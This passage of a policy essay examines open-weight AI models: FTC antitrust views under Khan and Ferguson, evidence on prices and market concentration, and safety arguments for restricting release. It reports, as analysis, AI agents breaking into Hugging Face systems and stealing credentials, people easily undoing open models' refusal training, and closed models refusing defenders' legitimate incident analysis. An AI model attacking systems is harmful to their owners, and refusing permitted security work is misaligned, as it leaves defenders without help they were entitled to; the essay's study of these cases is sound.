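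The order must also address the harm the violation caused. In the advertising case, Brinkema followed an earlier ruling against Microsoft, which allows structural remedies, such as a forced sale, only if there is a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. The National Law Review counts the open-sourcing of Google's auction logic among the structural remedies the government sought. If courts also treated publishing weights as a structural remedy, the government would have to show that the developer's dominance came largely from illegal conduct and not from better research.

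That would often be difficult. Suppose a developer builds the best model by fair means and then pays phone makers to exclude every other chatbot. A court could ban the payments, but ordering the developer to publish its weights would give away the results of honest work without opening the phones to competitors. The case for such an order would be stronger against a company that had published its models, waited until others depended on them, and then closed them to drive those others out. If a court held that closing the models was itself illegal, reopening them would be the obvious remedy.

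If developers illegally agreed to withhold weights, a court could simply forbid the agreement and let each developer decide for itself. Ordering them to publish the weights would go further than restoring competition, because some might have kept their weights private without the agreement.

A judge would probably have to delay enforcing even a well-founded order to publish weights until the appeals were over, because nobody can take published weights back. Mehta refused in May 2026 to suspend the search order during Google's appeal, reasoning that Google faced no immediate harm because any sharing of data was still months away. The government must give the court 45 days' notice before sharing starts, and Google can then ask again. A developer ordered to publish its weights would have a much stronger argument for delay, because publication would make its appeal pointless. In the search case,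 nearly two and a half years will have passed between Mehta's ruling that Google broke the law and the hearing of its appeal. A model that old would be of little use to anyone hoping to compete with the leading developers.

The court could avoid some of this by having the developer license its weights to approved companies, with security rules and a duty to delete the files if the developer won its appeal. The search order similarly uses qualified competitors and licence terms. But a model that only approved companies may hold is not an open-weight model. The founders whom Khan addressed at Y Combinator could not have downloaded it freely, and would have needed permission from a committee instead of from a closed developer.

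A court would also have to decide which models the order covered. AT&T had to give free licences only for patents it already held. An order limited to existing models would lose value with each new release, while one that covered future models would discourage the company from training them.

### The position after 2024

The FTC published one more substantial document on competition in AI before Khan left, a January 17, 2025 staff report on partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers (FTC, 2025). Staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, using the agency's power to make companies hand over internal documents.

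Two Republican commissioners, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the report but objected to its last part, in which staff discussed how the partnerships might affect competition. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) argued that a study of three partnerships, completed within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry. Ferguson noted that staff themselves had called the effects on competition "beyond the scope of this report", and advised readers to skip that part or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

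Ferguson nevertheless shared some of Khan's concerns. He thought AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and wanted the FTC to prevent them from taking control of AI developers to protect themselves. He was equally worried that hasty regulation could stifle the industry or drive it abroad. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, accepted that Google, Amazon and Microsoft played significant roles in shaping AI markets. She suggested that future studies examine whether agreements between such companies might restrict free speech. Neither commissioner discussed open weights. Ferguson became chair a few days later.

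In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the new administration also encouraged developers to publish open-source and open-weight models. It argued, as Khan had, that start-ups could use them without depending on a closed provider. It also argued that businesses and governments could use them without sending sensitive data to an outside company, and that American models might become global standards, which would serve the country's strategic interests. The White House left the choice to publish with developers and promised only a supportive environment. Like Khan's endorsement, this was a policy preference, but it came from higher in the government and rested more on rivalry with other countries than on the power of large companies at home.

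In the same plan, the White House called for a review of the FTC's investigations and orders from previous years to find any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That review would not cover Khan's endorsement of open weights, which was neither an investigation nor an order.

The FTC removed the July 10 staff post from its website in 2025. Gizmodo, citing a report by WIRED, counted at least three deleted posts about AI from Khan's time. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* named two others, which were about consumers' concerns and the risk of harm to consumers. The agency gave no explanation, and the deletions do not establish its position on open models, which the White House was promoting that year.

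The removal had no legal effect, because the post had created no duties or rights. The removal also did not commit the FTC to the opposite view. But a founder or lawyer who wants to know what the agency thinks of open weights can no longer find an answer where staff had posted one. In December 2026, the FTC's technology blog still listed 45 posts, the newest from January 2025, so the office that wrote the July 10 post has not used the blog to revise or replace it.

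The best evidence of current chair Ferguson's thinking on AI competition comes from a conference in Aspen in August 2026. He called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), and pointed to the almost weekly releases from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. When the interviewer asked whether four or five large developers were enough, he declined to give a number but said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling and that this was a good sign.

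Ferguson saw the main risks in chips, energy and construction. A company with a monopoly over one of these might use it to squeeze AI developers, or a company might buy its way into control of a chokepoint. FTC staff had raised similar fears about chips and cloud computing in 2023, and Khan had repeated them. But Khan thought open weights could help newcomers in the market for models, whereas Ferguson thinks competition there is already healthy. Published weights would do little about the risks he does see, because they don't supply chips or power.

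Ferguson's view does not refute Khan's. Frequent releases by a few rich companies are thin evidence that a newcomer could join them, and open models may be one reason competition is so fierce. Meta, one of the four companies he named, had published some of the best-known open-weight models. If developers stopped publishing open weights, prices might rise and new products might become harder to launch. Broadband Breakfast's account of the interview does not include his view on that. But he does not seem to take the present competition for granted, since a month later he voiced suspicion of antitrust exemptions for AI, as The Indian Express reported.

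## Whether open weights reduce concentration in AI markets

Ferguson sees fierce competition among AI developers, and Khan hoped open weights would bring more of it. Both could be right if free models help keep closed developers competing. That depends on how free models affect the price of paid ones.

### How a free model can lower prices

Foundation models are expensive to train, but copying them costs almost nothing. OpenAI spent around $100 million training GPT-4, according to NTIA, which compares AI models to books and television shows because most of the money goes into the first copy. Serving another customer takes only computing power. NTIA warns that such markets tend to be dominated by a few companies, since the most successful company can afford to make the best product.

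The developer of a closed model has to earn back what it spent on training, so it charges more than the model costs to run. It can do this because nobody else may sell the model without its permission. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Most of the closed models there had only one seller. Google's Gemini models, for instance, were available only from Google.

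Any company with enough chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. The host did not pay to train the model, so it has no training costs to recover. If it charges much more than the model costs to run, a competitor can offer the same model for less. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies selling access to models by December 2025, up from 27 in November 2024, and the growth came mainly from hosts of open models. Fourteen open models had at least ten hosts each.

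According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, competition among hosts pushes prices toward the cost of computing, but they may not fall that far. In the OpenRouter data, 137 open models had only one host, and hosts of the same model differed widely in speed. When a host cut its price by 10%, its sales rose in the short run by only slightly more than 10%. If customers had seen the hosts as interchangeable, sales would have risen far more.

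A closed developer can charge more than companies that host open models, as long as the extra cost is smaller than what the customer gains from a better model and saves by not switching. The closer a substitute customers consider the open model to be, the less extra the developer can charge.

### A start-up's monthly bill

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and charge less for input tokens, which the model reads, than for output tokens, which it writes. Suppose a start-up sells a customer-service tool that uses 1 billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens a month, and that its closed model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

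Those two prices are invented for the example. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of a model's abilities. At that discount, the two prices for a hosted open-weight model would be $0.30 and $1.50.

| | Input | Output | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
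| Hosted open-weight model | $300 | $300 | $600 |
| Closed model after its price rises by half | $4,500 | $4,500 | $9,000 |

The start-up would save $5,400 a month by switching at the old price and $8,400 at the new one. Suppose it estimates that switching would also cost it $7,000 a month in engineers' time and customers lost because of weaker answers. It would then stay at the old price and switch at the new one. The closed developer could raise its price by a little over a quarter, but not by half, without losing this customer.

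The 90% discount applies to models with equal scores, so the start-up would lose quality by switching if it had been using a closed model better than any open one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on a newer version of the same index, while the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. That difference might not matter for answering questions about late parcels, but it might matter a lot for writing software.

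The price difference can be larger than in the example. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on one from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

### Whether closed developers feel the pressure

If open models tightly limit closed developers' prices, those developers should cut prices when a good open model appears. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the market for running language models, reports that each major open release triggered measurable price cuts by closed competitors.

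Demirer and colleagues saw little sign of this. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, and a new version often cost about the same as the one it replaced. In weekly observations weighted by use, closed models changed price 0.9% of the time and open models 10.5%.

The two findings are easier to reconcile if closed developers respond in other ways, for example by offering a better model at the old price, which gives customers more for their money. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of the best performance available in 2023 has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Open models probably contributed to that, but so did more efficient computing and competition among closed developers. A price cut that follows an open release is weak evidence on its own that the release caused it, since a closed rival may have released something in the same month.

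Many buyers do not switch to open models even when switching looks cheap. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that closed models from outside China handled an average of 70% of tokens on OpenRouter over a year. MIT Sloan reports an estimate that the industry could save about $25 billion a year by choosing open models wherever they are the better buy. The estimate excludes switching costs, which Nagle, who helped produce it, considers a valid reason to stay with closed models.

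The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* lists other reasons. Engineering teams may not know the latest open models or may assume that open models are less safe. A closed provider may offer contractual assurances that a free download lacks, and some buyers are uneasy about models from China. Habit probably matters too. More than half of the firms in Demirer and colleagues' data used only one model in a given month, and most of the others still gave one model over 90% of their business.

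Some customers do switch, however. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace that the shares of open and closed models rise and fall with their relative prices and abilities. A closed developer can therefore lose some customers by raising its price, though fewer than a 90% discount would suggest.

### How far behind the open models are

The start-up in the example would have less reason to stay with its closed model if open models were as good as the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

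Epoch's comparison favors open models. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated its index many times from random samples of the results. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these runs. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. On the index, open models trailed by an average of 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

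The lag does not seem to be shrinking. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The true gap may be larger than Epoch's index shows, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers could not prepare for. Closed developers also withhold some of their strongest models, and Epoch can only score models with enough public results.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that tests can overstate the gap, because researchers often test an open model through an outside host, and a host that runs the model badly will lower its score. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, notes that standard tests give models only simple tools, whereas programmers use them inside elaborate software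 that some models have been trained to work with. The gap also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

A lag of a few months matters less to customers who do not need the best model. Demirer and colleagues found that most use on OpenRouter was of models well below the best available. Translation and role-play relied on much weaker models, while programmers wanted models close to the best. Open models therefore put the most pressure on prices for simple work and the least on prices for programming, which made up nearly half of recent use there.

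Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025. By August 2026, however, they judged two newer open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and other tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. If customers agree, closed developers will face cheap substitutes in the part of the market where they earn the most.

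### The effect on each layer

Companies that build applications have the most to gain from open weights. They pay less and get some protection from suppliers that also compete with them. NTIA notes that a closed developer may cut off a start-up that threatens its own products. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing open models, cites the start-up Thinking Machines, whose Tinker service offers only open-weight models. It also mentions popular programming tools, such as Cursor, that let users choose between open and closed models. These examples show that firms use open models to enter markets or give customers more choice, but not that any application market has become less concentrated.

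Open weights have clearly let new firms into hosting, as the growing number of hosts on OpenRouter shows. The evidence on model developers is mixed. Of the 85 developers whose models had appeared on OpenRouter by December 2025, 75 published open models and only 10 sold closed ones. The number of closed developers had not grown since April. But a developer can appear on OpenRouter and have hardly any customers.

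*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which antitrust agencies also use. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The study found that the HHI of the market for running language models had fallen from 4,558 to 2,086, roughly the change from two equal firms to five. It concluded that the market was correcting itself and that antitrust action had become less urgent.

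A Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,086 would still make the market highly concentrated under the 2023 merger guidelines from the FTC and the Justice Department, which set the threshold at 1,800. Open weights may also account for only part of the decline in the index. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and competition among a few closed developers can lower the index even without open models.

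Open models have made it easier to compete just behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about one-sixteenth as much computation to train its V3.2 model as OpenAI used for GPT-5, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. V3.2 came out four months after GPT-5 and scored 146 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Published weights can help new developers get this far by letting them study or build on earlier models. The Manhattan Institute notes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 build on Chinese models. But developers still need to do training that published weights can't replace if they are to overtake the leaders.

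Cloud companies can gain from open weights even when they also sell closed models. When Meta made Llama 2 available to businesses in 2023, a reporter asked Microsoft why it would support a competitor to its partner OpenAI. According to NTIA, a spokesperson answered that offering a choice of models would help keep Microsoft the "go-to cloud platform for AI work". Customers can move an open model to another cloud, which limits what Microsoft can charge. But civil liberties groups told NTIA that the large cloud companies had no obligation to host open models and could make competitors' models harder or more expensive to use.

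Free models may even increase demand for the leading chip supplier's products. Hugging Face reports that most models on its site work best on Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia has become the strongest contributor among the big technology companies that publish there. Nvidia has a reason to give models away because it sells the hardware to run them. China may be the exception, since developers there are releasing open models with explicit support for Chinese chips.

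NTIA therefore worried that open weights could create an impression of competition, with many developers offering models while a few companies control the computing power and skilled staff. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds that open models put pressure mainly on the model itself, which large companies sell as part of a wider package of services. A company that depends on selling access to a model may lose its profit margin before it has anything else to sell, while Google or Microsoft can make up the loss in cloud computing or applications. In that case, open weights would make models cheaper but strengthen the largest companies relative to the independent developers that compete with them.

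### What the usage figures measure

The most quoted evidence for the success of open models is download counts and the models' country of origin. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models for 36.5%. The text of Hugging Face's own report includes the 41% figure and states that China has overtaken the United States, but gives no figure for the American share.

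Download counts are a poor measure of how much open-weight models compete with closed ones. Automated software repeatedly downloads the same files, which inflates the counts, especially for small models. Half of all downloads are of models with 406 million parameters or fewer, about a thousandth of the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model. A company that downloads such a small model to sort documents probably would not have paid OpenAI for the job. But a hosting company may download a large model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

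Downloads are also highly concentrated. The 200 most popular models on Hugging Face, or 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of downloads. According to a later report on the site's data, which baeke.info (2026) summarised in November, the top 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2%.

Another common measure is how many models people have made by adapting an existing one. For Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, the Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 such models. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026, or over 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen. *The ATOM Report* (2026), also often cited on open models, relies mainly on the same Hugging Face data, so it is not an independent check.

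OpenRouter's figures are better for this purpose because they count the text that both open and closed models process. The Manhattan Institute correctly quotes *State of AI*'s finding that Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. But their average over the year was only 13.0%, slightly less than the 13.7% for open models from the rest of the world.

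The institute adds that Chinese developers handled more than 45% of weekly tokens by April 2026. That figure cannot come from the same study, whose data end in November 2025. It also measures the share of Chinese developers rather than of open models. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its models but keeps others closed, including Qwen3-Max. The 45% may therefore reflect Chinese competition more than open weights.

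Even the share of open models on OpenRouter is uncertain. Aubakirova and colleagues found that it had reached about one-third by late 2025. Demirer and colleagues, using data from the same marketplace, found that it had stayed below 30% and had declined since August. They left out free requests in parts of their analysis, which may explain some of the difference. OpenRouter attracts young companies and app developers and makes switching unusually easy, so the share of open models among large, established businesses could be quite different. Neither figure includes people who use ChatGPT directly.

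### Why companies publish models, and why they may stop

Open models are sold at low prices, and the companies that host them do not pay for the training. The developer therefore needs another reason to publish, which may have little to do with helping competitors. Widder, West and Whittaker, in *Open (For Business)* (2023), which NTIA quotes, argued that large technology companies use openness to entrench themselves, as they had done with open-source software. They also thought that the cost of computing would keep even the most open AI systems out of many people's reach.

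Governments may have similar motives. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), China's open models and its manufacturing strengthen each other. Free models let factories and logistics companies adopt AI cheaply, and their use of it produces real-world data.

Meta is the best test of the entrenchment argument, since few companies did more to promote open models. In *New research*, a paid message on Axios, Meta said that its Llama models had been downloaded 1.2 billion times and that open models were becoming the industry standard. But Alibaba's models now have more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined, according to Hugging Face, which suggests that openness did not lock developers in to Llama. Interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Developers who can download one free model can easily download another, so a company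 that publishes its weights has trouble turning popularity into control. It may have more control in chips or cloud services, where customers cannot leave so easily.

Meta's record offers more support for the fear that a developer will stop publishing its weights. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with weights that anyone could download, subject to restrictions on use. A year later, it introduced Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through an API. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch's index, against 158 for GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the strongest closed models at the time. Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released twelve days later, scored 152. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, open models would have come within about three points of GPT-5.4 Pro.

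Meta still released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*. How much it helps developers who relied on Llama depends on its licence terms and how close it comes to the models Meta keeps for itself. Meta's decisions partly fit Khan's warning about companies that open first and close later, but developers who had used Llama could switch to Qwen or DeepSeek.

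When one company stops publishing open models, the damage is limited as long as others continue, but developers find it harder to plan. The Manhattan Institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies publish open ones irregularly, so no one can count on the next release. If most major publishers stopped at once, their existing models would put less pressure on closed developers with each new closed release.

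Licences can also keep competitors out, as Khan warned. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models the licence fee separately from the cost of adapting a model, which falls with access to the weights. Restrictive licences have become less of a problem for companies willing to use Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute found that, among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases but only 29% of American releases carried the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which allow nearly any commercial use.

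### The argument over DeepSeek

When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, many people took it as proof that a newcomer could nearly match the leading American developers at a fraction of the cost. They disagreed about what that meant for antitrust.

Khan (2025) had just left the FTC's chair when she published *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants* in the New York Times, calling DeepSeek "the canary in the coal mine". DeepSeek had less money, data and computing power than America's largest technology companies, and the US government had barred Chinese firms from buying the best chips. It still challenged those companies cheaply, and she argued that this showed they had grown used to buying up competitors and keeping others out. She gave the example of Google, which developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 but left it largely unused until some of its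 researchers went elsewhere. She advised promoting competition at home rather than protecting a few national champions.

Khan also recalled arguing at the FTC that developers "should release enough information about their models" for smaller companies to compete. That position went further than what she told founders in July 2024, when she praised open weights but didn't ask anyone to publish them.

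Six days later, Jamison (2025) replied in *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy* that Khan had drawn the wrong lesson. He questioned how there could be too little competition if American companies were at risk of being overtaken. Khan and her allies had claimed that no newcomer could match the largest companies' data and computing power, but DeepSeek had found a way around this problem. Jamison thought this also undermined the antitrust cases against Google and Meta. He pointed to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of someone else's, and argued that if regulators made leading companies share their resources, others would copy more and invent less.

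Jamison had found a weakness in Khan's case. Khan had told founders that whoever controlled the raw materials could control the market, but DeepSeek's success suggested that a clever developer could manage with fewer of them. She could not easily use that success to show both that huge investments were unnecessary and that control over raw materials shut newcomers out.

But his conclusion about other markets does not follow. DeepSeek's success in training a good model cheaply does not show that a new search engine could replace Google as the default on millions of phones. And if DeepSeek did rely on distillation, its low costs depended partly on what American companies had already spent, which makes its success weaker evidence that anyone can build a leading model.

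Neither Khan nor Jamison said much about DeepSeek's decision to publish its weights. Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason* (2025) came closer to the question. It pointed out that DeepSeek had grown out of a hedge fund and was not one of the Chinese government's chosen champions. DeepSeek had learned from other developers' open models, then published its own for others to use.

The evidence since then partly supports each side. American closed models have kept their lead, so the danger Khan described has not come about, and new developers have kept entering the market without the antitrust action she wanted. But many of them publish their weights, as she had hoped developers would. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of all open-model use on OpenRouter. A year later, no open model had more than a quarter, because customers had moved to models from Alibaba, Moonshot,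 MiniMax and OpenAI.

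## Safety arguments for restricting open release

Open-weight models put pressure on prices because their developers give up control of them. The safety argument for restricting release starts from the same loss of control, since the developer cannot choose who uses the model. It has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. After publication, the developer can no longer see how people use the model, cut off those who misuse it or keep its safeguards in place.
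3. Some models can help people do severe harm, or soon will, for example in attacks on computer networks or with biological weapons.
4. A decision that nobody can reverse needs stronger evidence of safety than one a developer can correct later.

The conclusion is that a developer should keep a capable model's weights private until someone has shown that publishing them carries little risk.

Few people dispute that developers give up control over a model when they release its weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, also accepts that this loss of control is risky. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that publishing a model with such capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Closed developers keep control over their models and use it to respond to misuse.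 CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used its closed model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had been running an open model on their own machines, its developer might never have found out.

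The second premise needs some qualification. Companies that host open models know which models their customers run, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with hosts to monitor use. This monitoring would cover many start-ups, which rent access to open models, but a careful criminal would avoid such hosts. Researchers are also looking for training methods that would make open models safer after release, but AISI finds that people who hold the weights can currently often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests with ease.

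Most of the disagreement over the safety argument is about its conclusion that developers should wait before releasing a model's weights. Waiting has drawbacks too, because start-ups go without the model and outside researchers cannot study it. It is also unclear from the premises what the risk should be compared with. If a criminal can get the same help from a closed model or a search engine, keeping the weights private prevents very little.

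### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues designed a six-step test to measure how much open models add to existing risk. They tried it on automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software.

| Step | Their answer in February 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or governments use AI to find flaws they can exploit |
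| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them |
| 3. Assess the defences without open models | Companies layer their security, search their own software for flaws and pay outsiders who report them |
| 4. Look for evidence that open models add risk | No known case of successful malicious use; closed developers can monitor their users better but may not be able to tell attackers from defenders |
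| 5. Ask how easily defenders can respond | They can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and improved models do not tip the balance toward attackers |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. But they found that open weights had added considerable risk of sexual images being made of real people without their consent, one of the harms Khan mentioned in her speech, because users could fine-tune open image models on a particular person and run them on an ordinary laptop or phone.

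Kapoor and colleagues also applied their test to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies had therefore not shown that open models added risk, but this did not prove that the models were safe. The test is also not enough to decide whether to publish a model, because it does not compare the added risk with the benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

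The answers to steps 4 and 6 have become dated since 2024. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on average kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, then stalled. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The result demonstrates the model's capability on a network with no active defenders, and isn't evidence that criminals have succeeded with it. The assumption that defenders have better access to the best tools was tested in practice in July 2026.

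### An open model on the defenders' side

That month, Hugging Face discovered that AI agents had broken into some of its systems and stolen credentials. Its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the agents had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first sent the records to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

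The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. Using AI, they finished in hours work that would usually have taken days, and the attackers' data and the stolen credentials stayed within the company. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that had refused to help were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The attackers were OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

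The case supports open weights because the defenders benefited from a model whose provider could not refuse them, and because withholding weights would not have prevented an attack by closed models. But even Hugging Face, whose business is distributing open models, said its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. A closed provider could address the refusals by giving verified security teams special access, although the teams would still have to send sensitive data to an outside company.

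GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, weeks before the intrusion. If Z.ai had published it two months later, Hugging Face's defenders would have had to use an older model. AISI also judged GLM-5.2 the most capable open-weight model for cyber attacks at the time of its tests, so a cautious regulator would have been especially likely to hold it back.

### NTIA's advice, and what would have changed it

NTIA published its recommendations in July 2024, the month of Khan's speech. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open weights, but also too little evidence to rule out restrictions later. It said the government lacked the expertise to respond quickly, and advised it to build that expertise and monitor the models. A ban would have made it harder to gather evidence about what open models do.

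NTIA placed the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. For each risk, it asked the government to choose warning signs, a threshold and possible responses. If a threshold was crossed and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, the government could consider limiting access to the weights, for example by letting the public use a model only through a hosted service or by stopping its release altogether.

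It also told the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between when leading closed models gain a capability and when open models match it. Policymakers can use closed models to anticipate what open ones will be able to do. The runway matters because restrictions work best before any open model has the capability.

In a July 2026 study, AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber attack capabilities. It concluded that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities.

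AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. The short tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a specialist with ten years' experience. On these, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and V4-Pro five. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 was just under seven months behind. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading model for cyber attacks, so V4-Pro's lag on that test must have been more than seven months. The summary figure of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

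The gap may also have changed since. AISI warned that its figure could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large advances that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran on Moonshot's new model shortly before its weights were due for release. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

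In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) described a simulated network with stronger security. The two closed OpenAI models in the title, with their cyber safeguards turned off, broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. We cannot tell from the July figure when an open model will be able to do the same.

NTIA set no threshold, so it is unclear whether a delay of 4 to 7 months before a capability spreads would have changed its advice. A short delay is a reason for the government to act early, but it also means that restrictions on American developers achieve less if foreign developers keep publishing their models.

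### How much time a hold buys

Suppose American developers wait 12 months before publishing any model with a certain dangerous capability. The first closed model with that capability comes out on January 1. Without the wait, an American developer would have published an equivalent open-weight model the same day. A foreign developer outside the arrangement is four months behind and publishes its own equivalent on May 1.

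From May 1, anyone can download a model with that capability, so the hold has delayed public access by four months. For the other eight months it adds almost no protection, but it keeps the American models off the market and leaves customers who want open weights to the outsider. In general, a hold delays access by no more than the time the outsider needs to catch up. If the outsider were seven months behind, the same hold would delay access by seven months and add almost no protection for the remaining five.

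Even four months may overstate the delay. If American developers would normally have published an open model three months after the closed one, the hold would delay the capability's spread by only one month, from April 1 to May 1. But if the outsider relied on American open models, the hold might slow its progress. Stopping distillation might also slow it. Amodei claims that large-scale distillation helps bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones.

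The developers could end the hold after 12 months or as soon as someone else publishes an equivalent model, whichever comes first. Under the marginal-risk test, publishing a second model with the same capability usually adds little danger, so holding it back longer would have little benefit. However, someone would have to decide what counts as equivalent, and a developer that preferred to keep its models closed would have a reason to define the term strictly.

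The value of a four-month gap between closed and open models depends on the threat. AISI calls the gap preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. In biology, Amodei expects defences to take years even in the best case, so four months would help much less.

A longer delay would need other countries' cooperation. NTIA wrote that restrictions on weights depend largely on other countries agreeing to similar ones. Amodei thinks safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest. Where countries cannot agree, governments can restrict other things, such as dangerous physical materials, as NTIA suggested. They can also control exports, although Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce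 the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that this works only at the right chokepoints.

### Bans, tests and tiers

A developer that releases a model's weights loses control over how criminals use it, as well as how the start-ups Khan wanted to help use it. Licence terms cannot stop the criminals, who will ignore them. The safety argument conflicts with the FTC officials' hopes because a developer that keeps enough control to stop misuse also keeps control over start-ups.

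The competition and safety arguments conflict only over models capable enough to be dangerous. Nobody proposes to restrict the small models that companies download to sort documents. Suppose ten developers each have a new model, five open and five closed, and one model in each group has a dangerous capability. A ban on open weights would block all five open models, four of them harmless, and allow the dangerous closed one. Testing all ten and blocking those with a dangerous capability would stop only two, and start-ups would keep four of the five open models.

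In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The exemption matters for competition because large companies can afford long tests more easily than small companies can.

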